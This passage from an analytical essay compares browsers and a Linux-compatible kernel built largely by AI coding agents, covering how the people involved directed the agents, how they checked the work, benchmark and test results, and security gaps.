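Security is the biggest unknown, and nobody has published an audit of SWB. Rust prevents many of the memory errors that attackers exploit in other browsers, but it won't stop a browser from mistakenly letting one site read another site's data. Nobody would notice such a mistake while reading the news. Rašić could ask Claude whether SWB isolates pages from each other and from his files, but he would have to take the answer on trust. Opening random links in an unaudited browser that runs scripts is also risky.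 Having no saved cookies protects him from tracking and leaves a successful attacker fewer accounts to steal, but it doesn't prevent an attack on the computer itself.

### One agent or many

In the first days of SWB, Claude relied heavily on sub-agents, extra agents that the main one starts to handle parts of a job. Each worked on a different feature, but the features shared much of their code, so the agents kept editing the same files. Claude spent a great deal of time reconciling their changes and used up tokens extremely fast. To Rašić, the project seemed about to collapse.

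Rašić then made what he calls a project management decision to run one task and one agent at a time. Claude now implements, reviews, merges and tests each feature, or part of one, before starting the next. Sub-agents still help within a task, mainly so that the main agent doesn't have to hold every detail in its limited context window. Claude Opus 5.5 does the hardest work, and the cheaper Sonnet and Haiku models do the easier jobs. Rašić says the project has gone smoothly since then.

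Wilson Lin had similar trouble at Cursor until he assigned planners to divide up the work. Agents can work in parallel on a browser, but someone first has to design how they are organised. Rašić had no deadline, which made it much easier for him to do without that organisation.

Cursor's agents produced code much faster. By the company's count, they wrote more than 200,000 lines a day, while one-agent-one-browser grew by about 7,000 and SWB by about 8,000, not counting tests. Yet SWB, which took the longest, is the only one of the three browsers that someone is known to use regularly. SWB also had the advantage of Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than those available in January, so it isn't possible to say how much of the difference comes from working on one thing at a time.

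The fairest comparison is between the two January browsers. Both were built with GPT-5.2, though FastRender may have used it for only part of the work, and both could display well-known pages without running their scripts. Willison thinks the smaller one disproves the idea "that you need parallel agents to build a competent web renderer". This is true only for a renderer of that standard. FastRender's agents were also working on a JavaScript engine and other parts that the smaller browser left out. embedding-shapes also had the advantage of knowing what they had to match. Nobody has tested the two browsers on the same set of pages.

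A Hacker News user called vidarh agreed that the smaller browser showed a better way to build a browser but found it a less interesting demonstration. vidarh wrote that it is easy to get an agent to multiply one person's output, but hard to make output grow with the money spent on tokens when the limit is how much that person can read, review and direct. Cursor was trying to remove that limit. SWB suggests that it can be eased without a swarm, since Rašić reviews no code and gives far less direction per feature than embedding-shapes did with their screenshots. But he has not shown that spending more would speed up SWB, and his one attempt at running agents in parallel suggests that it might not.

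### How much expertise SWB needed

In January, embedding-shapes thought that trying to remove people from the process would cause too much trouble and give bad results. They wrote that they had seen nothing to suggest it was feasible, "but I'd be happy to be corrected". Ten months later, SWB is evidence that they were partly wrong, because a person with no say in the technical decisions got a browser that he uses and that does far more than embedding-shapes's.

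Neither maker is a browser expert. embedding-shapes is mainly a web developer who has long experience of how websites use a browser but little of how browsers work inside. embedding-shapes doubted they could have made their browser alone, because they didn't know enough about how programs draw windows on the three operating systems. Rašić is an experienced developer who had run a workshop on AI-assisted software engineering, but he had no chance to use any knowledge of browsers he might have when making SWB.

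He did use what he knew about running software projects. He gave Claude a goal he could check by looking at the screen and ruled out the shortcuts that would have made the result meaningless. When the parallel work went wrong, he recognised the problem within days and knew a way to fix it. Someone who had never managed a software project might have let the agents carry on or bought more tokens.

Much of the missing expertise came from Chromium. Thousands of engineers have already decided how a page should look, and Claude could answer almost any layout question by running a test in Chromium. embedding-shapes used Firefox in much the same way, with screenshots instead of measurements. A non-expert can therefore get surprisingly far with a new browser by checking it against older ones. Chromium helps much less with security, because attackers look for inputs that nobody thought to test. A browser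 specialist would know which protections to demand and how to test them, but Rašić's method leaves both to Claude.

SWB doesn't show that most developers could do the same, because people whose browser projects fail seldom write about them. One small failure is on record. Imustaskforhelp, the Hacker News commenter who had asked whether swarms were ever worthwhile, spent an evening trying to convert one-agent-one-browser from Rust to Go, letting the agent do what it wanted. The agent used up the last of the quota producing a big, buggy version that displayed Willison's blog with severe glitches. Imustaskforhelp was using Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model, on a small allowance, so the model and the budget may explain the failure as well as the lack of direction does. In the same discussion, Imustaskforhelp asked how an expert, a junior developer and a complete beginner would compare if each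 had one agent. Nobody there had an answer, and one success and one failure under such different conditions aren't enough to provide one.

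## Ladybird, a browser from a small expert team using agents

FastRender, one-agent-one-browser and SWB all came from people who were not browser experts. Ladybird's developers had already worked on their browser for more than three years when they announced in February 2026 that they had used coding agents to rewrite part of it. By the end of October, Ladybird passed almost as many Web Platform Tests as Firefox. It has been publicly available to download on Mac and Linux since 23 November.

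### Before the agents

Ladybird began inside SerenityOS, a hobby operating system created by Andreas Kling. The browser was written in C++ because SerenityOS allowed no other language. An old version of the project's FAQ, which a commenter pasted into the forum thread *Pwning the Ladybird Browser*, mentions almost half a million lines of C++. According to the timeline in Ladybird's *News*, the browser split from SerenityOS in June 2024, and a month later its founders launched a non-profit to develop it. That October, someone used it to order a pizza, and by August 2025 it supported Google Sheets.

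Sneddon (2026) reports in *Ladybird, the browser built from scratch, hits alpha* that the browser took four years to reach its November release, and TechSpot's *Ladybird is the first new browser engine in years* (2026) gives a slightly longer time. Most of that time had passed before the February announcement.

Ladybird has its own page engine and JavaScript engine, but it also uses outside code, so TechSpot overstates when it writes that every part of the browser comes from code the project controls. Willison (2026), in *Ladybird's first alpha release*, lists several outside components, including ffmpeg for video, the SQLite database, and the Skia and HarfBuzz libraries that FastRender also used. In December 2024, the developers replaced their own cryptography with OpenSSL, a widely used library. That was probably wise, since a mistake in cryptography rarely shows on the screen.

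Donations and sponsorships fund all of Ladybird's work. Its home page lists 40 current sponsors in five price bands, from $1,000 to $100,000 a year. If each pays the price of its band, sponsorships bring in about $537,000 a year, more than half of it from FUTO, Shopify and Cloudflare. The page doesn't list how much individuals donate. The project doesn't say how many people are on its "small full-time engineering team", but half a million dollars a year would pay for a handful of experienced engineers.

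But many more people than that wrote code for Ladybird. Its newsletter archive gives monthly contributor counts for most of the period from February 2025 to April 2026, and they range from 34 to 53. So the small expert team had a few dozen helpers each month until the summer of 2026.

### Porting part of the JavaScript engine

Ladybird's developers had wanted for some time to replace C++ with a language that guards against memory errors, such as Rust. Kling (2026), in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, explains that the project rejected Rust in 2024 because it was a poor fit for the web's deep object hierarchies. The project tried Apple's Swift language instead, but Swift never worked well enough alongside C++ and had limited support outside Apple's systems. Kling says the project made little progress for another year before he chose Rust.

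He began with the front part of LibJS, Ladybird's JavaScript engine. This code splits a script into words and symbols, builds a tree that represents its structure, and turns the tree into bytecode, a list of simple instructions for the engine to run. This front part depends little on the rest of the browser, and test262 covers it thoroughly.

Kling used two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. He chose which pieces to translate and in what order, set the style of the Rust code, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. After the translation was done, he had different models review the code several times for mistakes and bad patterns.

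Kling required the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. Agents usually work from a description of what the software should do, which they may misunderstand. Here the C++ code defined the correct output for every possible script, and a program could detect any difference. The Rust version even assigns temporary storage the same way the C++ version did, because otherwise the bytecode would differ. As a result, it reads like translated C++, and Kling expects to simplify it once the project can retire the original.

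The port came to about 25,000 lines and took about two weeks. Kling reports no regressions in 52,898 test262 tests or in 12,461 of Ladybird's own, though any test that the C++ version failed could still fail. He also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output on every script. The benchmarks that the project tracks showed no loss of speed. In its February 2026 newsletter, Ladybird announced that the Rust version was on by default on all platforms.

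Kling estimates that the same work would have taken him "multiple months" by hand. If that means two to six months, the speedup was roughly 4x to 13x. He knows the code as well as anyone, but his estimate can't be checked because nobody did the job by hand.

The speedup also may not apply to other work on a browser. The port added no features, and it had a correct answer to check against for every input, which few programming tasks have. Even with these advantages, the agents wrote only about 1,800 lines a day, a quarter of what embedding-shapes got from one agent. However, Kling checked the code far more carefully, and it went straight into a browser that other people were already using and developing.

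### Moving and rebuilding the rest of the engine

The porting went faster than Kling suggested in February, when he called it "a sidetrack that runs for a long time". The HTML parser moved to Rust in May. The code that matches CSS rules to elements and the code that positions boxes on the page followed in July, according to Ladybird's July 2026 newsletter. By the August 2026 newsletter, the CSS parser and the painting code had moved too.

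The project hasn't said how much of this code agents wrote. TechSpot describes the porting as AI-assisted, and Kling wrote in June that the maintainers use AI tools every day, so agents probably wrote much of it.

The team checked the CSS parser much as Kling had checked the JavaScript code. It ran the C++ and Rust parsers on the full test suite, compared the results, and deleted each part of the C++ only when no differences remained. The new parser was also faster.

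This approach also worked for new designs, which had no old version to match. In August, the developers replaced the part of the engine that calculates each element's style. When something on a page changes, browsers usually mark everything the change might affect and recalculate its style. Ladybird's new style engine tracks which CSS rules depend on each change and stops as soon as a recalculated result is unchanged. This is easy to get wrong, so the developers wrote a slow version without the shortcuts and checked each shortcut against it. They recorded visits to real websites, replayed millions of events from them, and counted any difference as a failure.

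They treated layout similarly. Ladybird now saves the positions it has calculated and reuses them when nothing relevant has changed. In a test mode, it recalculates them anyway and deliberately crashes if the results differ.

These checks may be the experts' most important contribution. Claude could compare SWB with Chromium only by looking at finished pages. Ladybird's developers know which internal steps can go wrong unnoticed and can build a comparison for each.

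Ladybird's score on StyleBench, a test of how quickly a browser updates styles, rose from about 3.5 to about 83 during August. On a MacBook at the end of the month, it scored 116.3, compared with 103.8 for Chrome, 129.5 for Safari and 232.8 for Firefox. However, StyleBench measures the kind of change that the new style engine handles well, and the team says the engine was still slower than the usual approach on many other workloads.

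According to Ladybird's October 2026 newsletter, the browser gained a compiler that turns frequently run JavaScript into machine code. The developers had earlier decided against one and concentrated on making their interpreter faster. They changed their minds because doubling the interpreter's speed would have taken a huge effort and only cut a 300-millisecond freeze to 150 milliseconds, which people would still notice.

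The engine records what kinds of values a piece of code handles in its early runs, and the compiler assumes that later runs will handle the same kinds. For example, it may assume that a certain value is always a whole number. If an assumption turns out to be wrong, the engine goes back to the interpreter and compiles the code again. To find bugs, the developers ran automatically generated programs through both the compiler and the interpreter and compared the results. Ladybird's score on Octane, an older JavaScript benchmark, rose 4.7-fold during the month.

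The team also replaced its WebAssembly engine. The new engine scores about seven times as high as the old one on the benchmark programs that both can run. It can start Linux in an emulated PC inside a web page in 1.8 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for Chrome.

In October, Ladybird also began handling style and layout at the same time as JavaScript, so buttons still react to the mouse and animations that change the layout keep moving while a script is running. The developers know of no other browser that can do this. If they are right, the agents had no finished example to follow in Chromium or Firefox, though the developers don't say whose idea it was.

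### Five days on the Web Platform Tests

The clearest result from agents also came in October. From 22 to 27 October, the number of Web Platform Tests subtests that Ladybird passed rose from about 2.12 million to about 2.18 million. A single test file may contain many subtests. The team had directed agents to the suite and asked them to "fill in missing functionality", and the agents made many small fixes. Over the whole month, the largest gains were about 30,000 subtests in CSS and 10,000 in text editing.

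That is roughly 12,000 new passes a day, compared with about 600 a day in the rest of October. One day of the push brought more new passes than all of August 2025, when 43 people contributed.

On 26 October, Ladybird overtook Safari Technology Preview, Apple's test version of Safari, in the number of subtests passed. At the end of the month, Chrome passed 2,244,397 subtests, Firefox 2,189,315, Ladybird 2,184,722 and Safari Technology Preview 2,172,990.

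Earlier newsletters make the gain look less exceptional. They give these figures for the months in which Ladybird reported its progress most precisely:

| Ladybird newsletter | Subtests gained | Total at the end of the month |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 8,106 | 1,839,962 |
| September 2025 | 13,405 | 1,853,367 |
| October 2025 | 111,431 | about 1.96 million |
| February 2026 | 7,379 | 1,998,398 |
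| June 2026 | 3,366 | 2,078,912 |
| July 2026 | 108 | 2,079,020 |
| August 2026 | 9,657 | 2,088,677 |
| October 2026 | 75,650 | 2,184,722 |

In October 2025, months before the project announced that it was using agents, Ladybird gained 50% more subtests than in October 2026. Feedbagel's *Ladybird Browser Project Progress Report* quotes that month's newsletter, where the only explanation for the gain is "solid progress". Such jumps can have ordinary causes. Adding one missing feature may let thousands of subtests pass, and the suite itself keeps growing.

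Even so, the gain over those five days is hard to explain without the agents. The team, the code and the tests were the same as a week earlier, and the newsletter attributes the gain to many small fixes rather than one large feature. Part of the effect came from the decision to work on the tests. The project had shifted its focus to real websites in January, so easy gaps in test coverage had probably built up. A few people working only on the tests for five days would have closed some of those gaps without agents, but surely not enough to gain 60,000 subtests.

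Ladybird hasn't published how many agents it used, what they cost or how the maintainers reviewed so many fixes. Willison wanted to know which models the project had used. Claude Opus 5.5 is a plausible candidate because it had come out a month earlier.

### What a near-equal score says about websites

Ladybird passes about 97 percent of a test suite that, according to Willison, has roughly 2.25 million subtests. This is good evidence that it covers most of the web's published standards, and neither FastRender nor the two browsers made by one person has anything comparable. The score can also matter commercially, because Apple requires a 90 percent pass rate before it will consider another company's browser engine for the iPhone. Ladybird named that threshold as its next target in its February 2025 newsletter.

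The score counts every subtest equally, even though websites use some features more than others. In August, about a quarter of Ladybird's gain came from about 2,500 subtests of the information a browser sends a site about the page the visitor came from. In July, Ladybird gained only 108 subtests, but it added undo and redo and private browsing, displayed GitHub's code review page better, and showed a 3D city map that had been blank for two years.

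Some websites fail in Ladybird for reasons unrelated to web standards. The New York Times and CNN sent it broken pages because they didn't recognise its name. Both sites displayed properly once Ladybird stopped giving them its name, so the developers added a public list of sites that need this exception. In June, the developers got WhatsApp's website to show its login screen instead of an "unsupported browser" message.

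In other cases, such as how many keystrokes a browser should undo at once, there is no written standard to test against. The developers ran a very large editing test in other browsers, recorded what happened to the text and the cursor, and matched those results. Embedding-shapes and Rašić had used Firefox and Chromium in much the same way, so even experts depend on established browsers for part of their specification.

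A browser can also follow the standards and still be unpleasant to use. In Ladybird, one page on the sports site Strava used more and more memory until none was left. In August, the developers cut the memory it was holding from 17.8 gigabytes to 61 megabytes. Ladybird is also slow, at least on broad tests. In August, the team called its benchmark scores modest next to those of the mature engines. Ladybird's score on Speedometer 3, which imitates ordinary web applications, rose from about 2.5 at the start of August to 8.6 at the end of October.

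Ladybird still passes about 60,000 fewer subtests than Chrome. Users may never notice most of these failures, but a single missing function can break a site.

### Why the project stopped taking outside code

On 5 June 2026, Ladybird stopped accepting pull requests (proposed code changes) from anyone except its maintainers, and closed all the public ones that were still open. Kling (2026) writes in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird* that this was not an easy decision, because many of the maintainers had entered open source by sending in patches.

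Kling argues that a large patch used to take a lot of effort, which made it a fair sign of good faith. People who kept doing good work and fixing their mistakes gradually earned trust. AI tools have made it easy to produce something that looks like serious work, so a patch is now much weaker evidence about the person who submitted it. His concern covers attackers as well as careless contributors. Some attackers have already spent long periods earning the trust of open-source projects in order to abuse it, and in a browser they may need only one well-hidden flaw.

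He also gives a reason that has less to do with AI. The maintainers have to understand every change, fit it into the design and deal with its consequences. "Whether code was typed by hand is beside the point", he writes. He wants whoever introduces a change to be responsible for it.

Ladybird therefore uses agents heavily but no longer accepts code from strangers, whether or not an agent wrote it. The two policies are consistent if the main constraint is the attention of people who know the browser well. A maintainer who directs an agent knows what its code is supposed to do and can stop the agent early, but has to work out the purpose of a stranger's patch from the code.

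The drawback is that the project has fewer ways to find new maintainers. In March 2026, 19 of its 49 contributors were making their first change to Ladybird. Newcomers can still report bugs, test websites and discuss the design, but they can't show through their code that they would make good maintainers.

### The alpha and its security

The team worked to limit what an attacker could do after finding a bug. In June, it turned on sandboxing for the browser's helper processes by default on Linux and macOS. In July, it confined the blocks of raw memory available to scripts to a separate region, because almost every demonstrated attack on Ladybird had used them. A faulty access can still damage other data in that region, but it can't reach the rest of the program. In August, the team extended this protection to JavaScript's own objects.

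In April, *RCE in Ladybird* (Dang and Duong, 2026) had shown why the work was needed. It described a flaw that let an attacker run code through the browser, which Dang and Duong found by combining an AI model with their own expertise. Attackers' unfamiliarity with a new engine may not protect it. Calif's *MAD Bugs* argues that fast JavaScript engines are similar enough for Claude to apply what it knew about attacking other engines.

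In September, Ladybird worked with Trail of Bits, a security firm, to harden its browser against attack. Having outside experts is an advantage over SWB, whose security nobody has examined. But hardening doesn't certify that a browser is safe. The September work also can't have covered the finished versions of the JavaScript compiler and the new WebAssembly engine, which arrived in October.

The alpha followed on 23 November for macOS and Linux. TechSpot reports that a Windows version will come later. In the announcement, *Ladybird is now in alpha*, Kling (2026) warns that some sites won't work and that the browser will sometimes crash. He writes that "we make no promises" about security. He expects people to hack a new browser "over and over", invites them to start, and asks them to tell the project how they did it.

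Willison tried the alpha on the day it came out. It felt fast, and most of the sites he opened worked. It also ran some demanding pages, including a video compressor and a version of Python, both running as WebAssembly. One of his own projects, Datasette Lite, failed to start because Ladybird lacked a function for exchanging messages with background scripts. He reported the problem, then found that the developers had already marked the function as missing in the source code.

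He plans to keep Ladybird for anonymous browsing but won't sign into GitHub, Gmail or any other sensitive account with it. That rules out much of what people use a browser for. Passing many more subtests would not change his decision, because he worries about what a hostile page could do.

### How much of the progress came from AI

The nearest comparison is Ladybird's own past, because nobody has developed the same browser over the same months without agents. Ladybird gained about 225,000 subtests in the year to the end of February 2026, or 18,700 a month, and about 186,000 in the next eight months, or 23,300 a month. The monthly rate rose by only a quarter, and it would not have risen without the five-day push.

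The test totals almost certainly understate how much the work sped up. The team spent much of 2026 on Rust, speed and security, which add few passing tests. The easiest tests were also already passing by then, as the developers had written in February 2025 that "the low-hanging fruit is exhausted".

Ladybird merged 1,032 pull requests from February to April 2026, 21 percent more than the 854 it merged in the same months of 2025. The monthly contributor counts for those periods add up to 118 in both years, so the increase didn't come from extra people. In May 2026, the project merged 464 pull requests, up from 261 a year earlier. These counts are a rough measure of output, since a pull request can do anything from fixing a typo to replacing a parser, but they suggest a moderate rise from February to April and a larger one in May.

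After that, the comparison is no longer reliable, because the June policy removed the outside contributors. Willison's chart of weekly commits climbs steeply from July to a peak in late October. Since fewer people were allowed to commit, each maintainer was probably contributing far more than before. But the maintainers also had fewer outside patches to review, and the paid team may have grown, as Cloudflare alone gave $100,000 in September 2025. The models also improved during the year, so even a clean before-and-after comparison would mix several different tools.

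For a team that hopes to start a browser from scratch, the earlier human work matters more than any of this. At the end of February, Ladybird already passed 91 percent of the subtests that it would pass in October. The agents that filled in missing functions that autumn were adding to an engine whose structure people had worked out over several years. In January 2026, the project credited a year of heavy investment in test suites and benchmarks with giving it a "solid, well-tested foundation". Ladybird is therefore strong evidence that experts with a working browser can rebuild large parts of it quickly, but much weaker evidence that they could have reached the same point from scratch in a year.

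The release date didn't move much either. Cliffipedia's *Ladybird (web browser)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article from before the switch to Rust, gives the plan as an alpha in 2026, a beta in 2027 and a stable version in 2028. The alpha arrived on schedule, five weeks before the end of the year. It was probably a much better browser than the planners had in mind, but by August most of the work left before the public release was no longer on the engine. The team still had to build crash reports, signed installers, automatic updates and a download page.

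## Ginux, a Linux-compatible kernel made in eleven days

In October 2026 Gregory Kurtzer announced Ginux, a new operating-system kernel that one coding agent had written under his direction in eleven days. It could start Rocky Linux 10 far enough for someone to log in. Kurtzer started with an empty project, whereas Ladybird's agents worked on an engine that people had spent years designing.

Kurtzer co-founded CentOS, a free rebuild of Red Hat's commercial Linux distribution, and launched Rocky Linux as its replacement after Red Hat ended CentOS Linux. He also co-founded CIQ, which sells support for Rocky Linux (Prakash, 2026, *Rocky Linux Creator Built a New "Not Linux" Kernel in 11 Days*). The fullest account of his technical report is a Chinese article, Huxiu's *Linux内核也能造了？* (2026). According to that article, his earlier work includes Singularity, which runs containers (programs packaged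 with the files they need), and Warewulf, which manages clusters of computers. None of these projects is a kernel. Kurtzer's expertise seems to lie mainly in what software needs from the kernel it runs on, which was useful for this project.

Kurtzer's reference point was a C compiler that Anthropic's agents had written earlier in the year. A compiler can be checked with test suites and against the output of existing compilers, but it is harder to tell whether a new kernel is correct. He wanted to know whether an expert directing an agent could produce a kernel at all, what documents and checks would keep the work going, and how good the result would be.

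### Running Linux programs without Linux

The programs that run on top of a kernel are called its userland. In *Creating a Useless Linux Userland*, Carney (2026) kept the Linux kernel and wrote his own tiny userland. Kurtzer instead kept the userland and replaced the kernel.

This is possible because compiled programs communicate with Linux through fixed conventions. To print a word on an ordinary PC, a program puts the number 1, which means "write", in one of the processor's registers. It uses three other registers to specify where to send the text, the text's address in memory and its length, and then executes a special instruction that hands control to the kernel. The kernel prints the word and returns the number of bytes written, or returns an error code if it fails. Similar conventions determine how the kernel loads a program, how it lays out data in memory and how it interrupts a program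 that has to stop. A kernel that follows these conventions, which together make up the Linux ABI (application binary interface), can run existing Linux programs unchanged.

Ginux has its own memory management, scheduler, file systems, network code and device support, written mostly in Rust. Kurtzer calls Linux a "personality" that the kernel presents to programs. Linux is the only personality so far, but he has suggested that BSD, another family of operating systems, might follow, according to TechSpot's *CentOS co-founder creates a Linux-compatible kernel in just 11 days*.

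Other people had already written Linux-compatible kernels in Rust. *Asterinas* (Koistinen, 2025) described such a kernel more than a year earlier. Kurtzer makes the modest and probably correct claim that Ginux shows "the rapid integration of established systems mechanisms". The new part is how quickly he built it and how little of the code he wrote.

Programs on Ginux run inside *domains*. Each domain has its own processes, memory, files and permissions, and Ginux can start or stop each one separately. Ginux fills a domain with files by downloading, checking and unpacking a standard container image, which is how it installs Rocky Linux 10. Container images usually leave out much of a full installation, such as the kernel and hardware management tools, so "boots Rocky Linux 10" probably describes a smaller system than a normal server installation.

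The project presents domains as a stronger barrier than Linux containers, but for now this is a design goal. All the domains depend on the same Ginux kernel to keep them apart, and no independent security expert has examined that kernel.

### How Kurtzer directed the agent

Kurtzer calls his division of labour between expert and agent *human-directed agentic engineering*, and his report describes it as two loops.

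In the outer loop, Kurtzer turned a general aim into an architecture and a set of limits, and then into *gates*, which were checks the kernel had to pass before the work moved on. He looked at how the kernel behaved and accepted the result, corrected the agent or changed the priorities. In the inner loop, which needed no supervision, the agent wrote code, built the kernel and booted it in the QEMU emulator. It then took measurements, analysed failures, revised the code and repeated the earlier tests to make sure they still passed.

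Nearly all of this happened in one continuous task in OpenAI's Codex, using the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Prakash says architecture documents kept the agent on course over the eleven days. For the three-day browser, embedding-shapes instead started a new session after each successful change.

The most important gate was systemd, the program that starts and supervises everything else on Rocky Linux. Its responsibilities include logging, network configuration, device management and user sessions (Whittaker, 2026, *systemd Enters the Rust Era With Version 263-rc1*). It therefore uses many kernel features, and a mistake in one of them may stop the whole system from starting. It also has particular requirements for running inside a container, so Ginux got domains before container support.

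Choosing systemd was a good use of expertise. A less experienced developer might have aimed for a command line, which requires much less of the kernel, and thought the kernel was nearly done once it appeared.

Kurtzer had to intervene often. In replies on X that Huxiu reports, he said that he chose Codex because it wasted fewer tokens on side issues, but that he still had to keep bringing it back to the task. He disliked some large blocks of its code. He had decided not to fix anything himself, and closed his code editor to avoid the temptation. When the agent did something wrong, he could only give it new directions, and it often deleted the bad code and tried again. When someone asked whether he managed this with a list of prohibitions or by watching the output and correcting it, he said he used a lot of gates.

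Kurtzer's role was somewhere between those of the two people who made browsers alone. Like Rašić, he had the agent write all the code. Rašić also left every technical decision to the agent, whereas Kurtzer made the main ones and knew enough about the code to object to parts of it.

### Why correct output can hide a fault

Kurtzer thinks that *vibe coding*, in which someone gives an agent little guidance and accepts whatever it produces, would not have worked for Ginux. Many kernel faults produce output that looks right even though the kernel has broken Linux's rules or failed to isolate programs from each other. He says some problems took expert knowledge to recognise, including faulty "fork" and "exec" behaviour.

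Fork and exec are the usual way to start a program on Linux. When someone types a command, the command line (the shell) calls fork, and the kernel makes a copy of the shell. The copy then calls exec, and the kernel replaces it with the requested program. Copying all of the shell's memory would be slow, so the original and the copy share it at first. The kernel marks the shared memory as read-only, and when either process tries to change part of it, the kernel gives that process its own copy of that part.

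A common mistake in kernel programming (an illustration, not an example from Kurtzer's account) is to leave the shared memory writable for the new process. The new process changes a few values before it becomes the requested program, and those changes end up in the original shell's memory. If the command was to list some files, the correct list still appears on the screen, so a test that checks for the list passes. Several commands later, the shell crashes in code unrelated to starting programs.

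An agent that investigates only the crash may spend hours looking in the wrong place, or add a workaround that hides the symptom. Someone who knows what a fork has to guarantee can ask for a better gate, a small test program that stores a value and forks. The new process changes the value, and the original process checks that its own value hasn't changed. This test fails immediately and points to the memory code. The agent can then mark the memory as read-only for both processes and clear the old permissions the processor has stored. It reruns the earlier tests and keeps the new one so that the mistake can't return unnoticed.

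Existing programs provided many tests that nobody had to design. OpenNET's *Основатель CentOS и Rocky Linux представил Linux-совместимое ядро Ginux, написанное на Rust* (2026) lists musl, glibc, BusyBox and systemd as software that the project used to find failures its artificial tests had missed. musl and glibc are two implementations of the C library, through which most Linux programs make system calls. They sometimes use different calls for the same job, so a kernel that works with one may fail with the other.

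### What came out of the eleven days

The agent produced about 139,000 lines of code, including tests, in 1,037 commits, or about one every 15 minutes around the clock. The kernel is small compared with Linux, whose driver for AMD graphics cards alone is about 45 times as long.

Huxiu reports that Ginux cost about $8,000 in fees for using the model through OpenAI's API. It doesn't give a source for the figure, and the English-language coverage gives no cost, so the number is best treated as rough. It is plausible, though, since Rašić estimated that SWB would have cost $7,000 to $10,000 at pay-per-use prices. The $8,000 excludes Kurtzer's time, and eleven days of an experienced engineer's attention could easily be worth as much.

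Ginux can run selected programs from Alpine Linux, a small distribution, and it starts Rocky Linux 10 with systemd as far as `multi-user.target`. In this state, the usual background services have started and people can log in through a text screen, without a graphical desktop. Reaching it is an achievement for a new kernel because processes, memory, files, timers and communication between programs must work together. It doesn't show that every service works, because systemd normally treats services as optional for this target and can reach it even if several have failed.

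No team wrote the same kernel without AI, so nobody knows how much time the agent saved. TechSpot says a kernel usually takes experienced engineers years, but such kernels are far more complete than Ginux. Kurtzer's report says a small working kernel is not hard to make in itself. For a fair comparison, a developer of similar experience would have to reach the same systemd gate without AI. That would very likely take much longer than eleven days, though nobody knows whether it would take months or years.

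Kurtzer also didn't have the best model available. Prakash points out that OpenAI had already released GPT-6.1 by the time of the announcement.

### What 82 complete system calls mean for a program

System-call coverage is the clearest published measure of how complete Ginux is. The project's baseline is Linux 6.12, which has 375 system calls on ordinary PCs.

| Status in Ginux | Calls | Share | What a program can expect |
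|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 82 | 22% | The call should behave as it does on Linux |
| Partial | 245 | 65% | Some uses of the call work and others don't |
| Blocked | 48 | 13% | Ginux refuses the call |

These shares don't mean that 22 percent of Linux programs work. Programs use some calls constantly, such as those for reading and writing files, and others almost never. A simple program may run perfectly if the complete calls are mostly the common ones, but a single missing feature can stop a complicated program.

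Nearly every substantial program probably depends on some of the partial calls. Rocky Linux almost certainly does, since systemd and the services it starts use a wide range of the interface. A partial call may be good enough for one program and useless to another. For example, Linux programs control devices through a call named `ioctl`, which takes a number that specifies the operation. A kernel could support the few operations that a text screen needs and still lack most of the thousands that exist.

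The 48 blocked calls may cause less trouble than the partial ones. OpenNET says the project blocks them for security reasons. Some Linux calls load new code into the kernel or replace the running kernel, and it would be sensible for a kernel meant to isolate programs to block such calls. A blocked call is also easy to handle, since many programs already try a newer call first and switch to an older one if the kernel returns an error.

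A partial call is more dangerous if it reports success without doing the whole job. A database, for instance, may confirm a customer's payment only after the kernel reports that the record is on disk. If the kernel reports this too early, the fault stays hidden until the power fails and the record is lost. Nothing published about Ginux suggests that it has this fault, but a count of partial calls doesn't distinguish calls that clearly reject what they don't support from calls that only appear to succeed.

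The count also leaves out parts of Linux that programs rely on but that have no dedicated call. Linux presents much information about processes and devices as special files, which programs read with the ordinary file calls. A kernel could complete all 375 calls and still give a program the wrong contents for these files.

Web Platform Tests test a browser in much more detail, with more than two million separate checks. Ginux could be tested at closer to that level of detail with the Linux Test Project, a public collection of tests that make system calls with many different arguments, including invalid ones. A published score on it would give more information about Ginux than the three categories do.

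### The speed comparison with Linux

In Kurtzer's tests, Ginux booted Rocky Linux 10 to a login in 12.9 seconds, compared with 42.6 seconds for the Linux kernel. Both ran in a virtual machine with one processor core and 2 gigabytes of memory, on a Mac with an Apple processor.

The difference is less impressive than it looks because the two systems weren't doing the same work. Huxiu explains that Ginux didn't have to load its kernel again and that its files were already cached in memory. In effect, Ginux was starting a new domain on a running system, while Linux was starting a computer. A fairer comparison would be with the time Linux takes to start Rocky Linux in a container, which might well be shorter.

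The project also compared Ginux and Linux using sysbench, a common benchmark program. It ran each three-second test nine times on each system and used the median. Ginux scored higher than Linux on the processor and thread tests and lower on the memory test, with differences ranging from a few percent to the low teens.

These results are closer to a like-for-like comparison, but they are weak evidence of the kernel's quality. The processor test searches for prime numbers and hardly uses the kernel, so any kernel that lets the program run without too many interruptions should get almost the same score. The thread test is more informative because the kernel has to switch between threads that are waiting for one another. But running it on a single core avoids one of the hardest problems in a modern kernel, keeping many cores from interfering with each other.

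The benchmark also partly measures how fast QEMU translates PC instructions, which the Mac's processor can't execute directly. None of the three tests involves a disk or a network, where a young kernel is more likely to be slower. They do show that Ginux has no serious slowdown in basic operations.

### What Ginux lacks

Ginux runs only in QEMU, a program that emulates a computer in software. It doesn't support physical computers, graphics processors (GPUs) or NVMe, the standard that most current solid-state drives use. Linuxiac's *CentOS Founder Builds Linux-Compatible Rust Kernel with AI in Just 11 Days* (2026) describes the emulated computer that Ginux supports, which has a standard Intel design and *virtio* devices. Virtio is a common interface for virtual disks and network cards. A virtio driver is much easier to write than a driver for a physical device, because virtio's designers had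 no real hardware to accommodate and could keep the interface simple.

A kernel that runs only in virtual machines could still be useful, since much of the world's server software runs in them. But OpenNET reports that the project's long-term aim is to run parts of AI systems in isolated containers. Most heavy AI computation runs on GPUs, so for this aim the lack of GPU support is a bigger problem than the lack of support for laptops or printers.

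Linuxiac also lists networking, file systems, resource limits and security as areas that need substantial work. Resource limits stop one program from taking all the memory or processor time. Without reliable limits, a faulty program in one domain could slow or halt programs in other domains, even if the kernel protects their data.

Nobody independent has audited the kernel's security. Rust's protection against memory errors is limited in a kernel, which has to do things the language's rules can't check, such as changing the tables that set which memory each program may use. The fork mistake described above could occur in Rust as easily as in C. A serious bug in a kernel is also worse than one in a browser, because the kernel enforces the browser's sandbox.

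Ginux is therefore a demonstration, though Kurtzer has published the code for anyone to experiment with.

### Reactions, and what Kurtzer thinks is still hard

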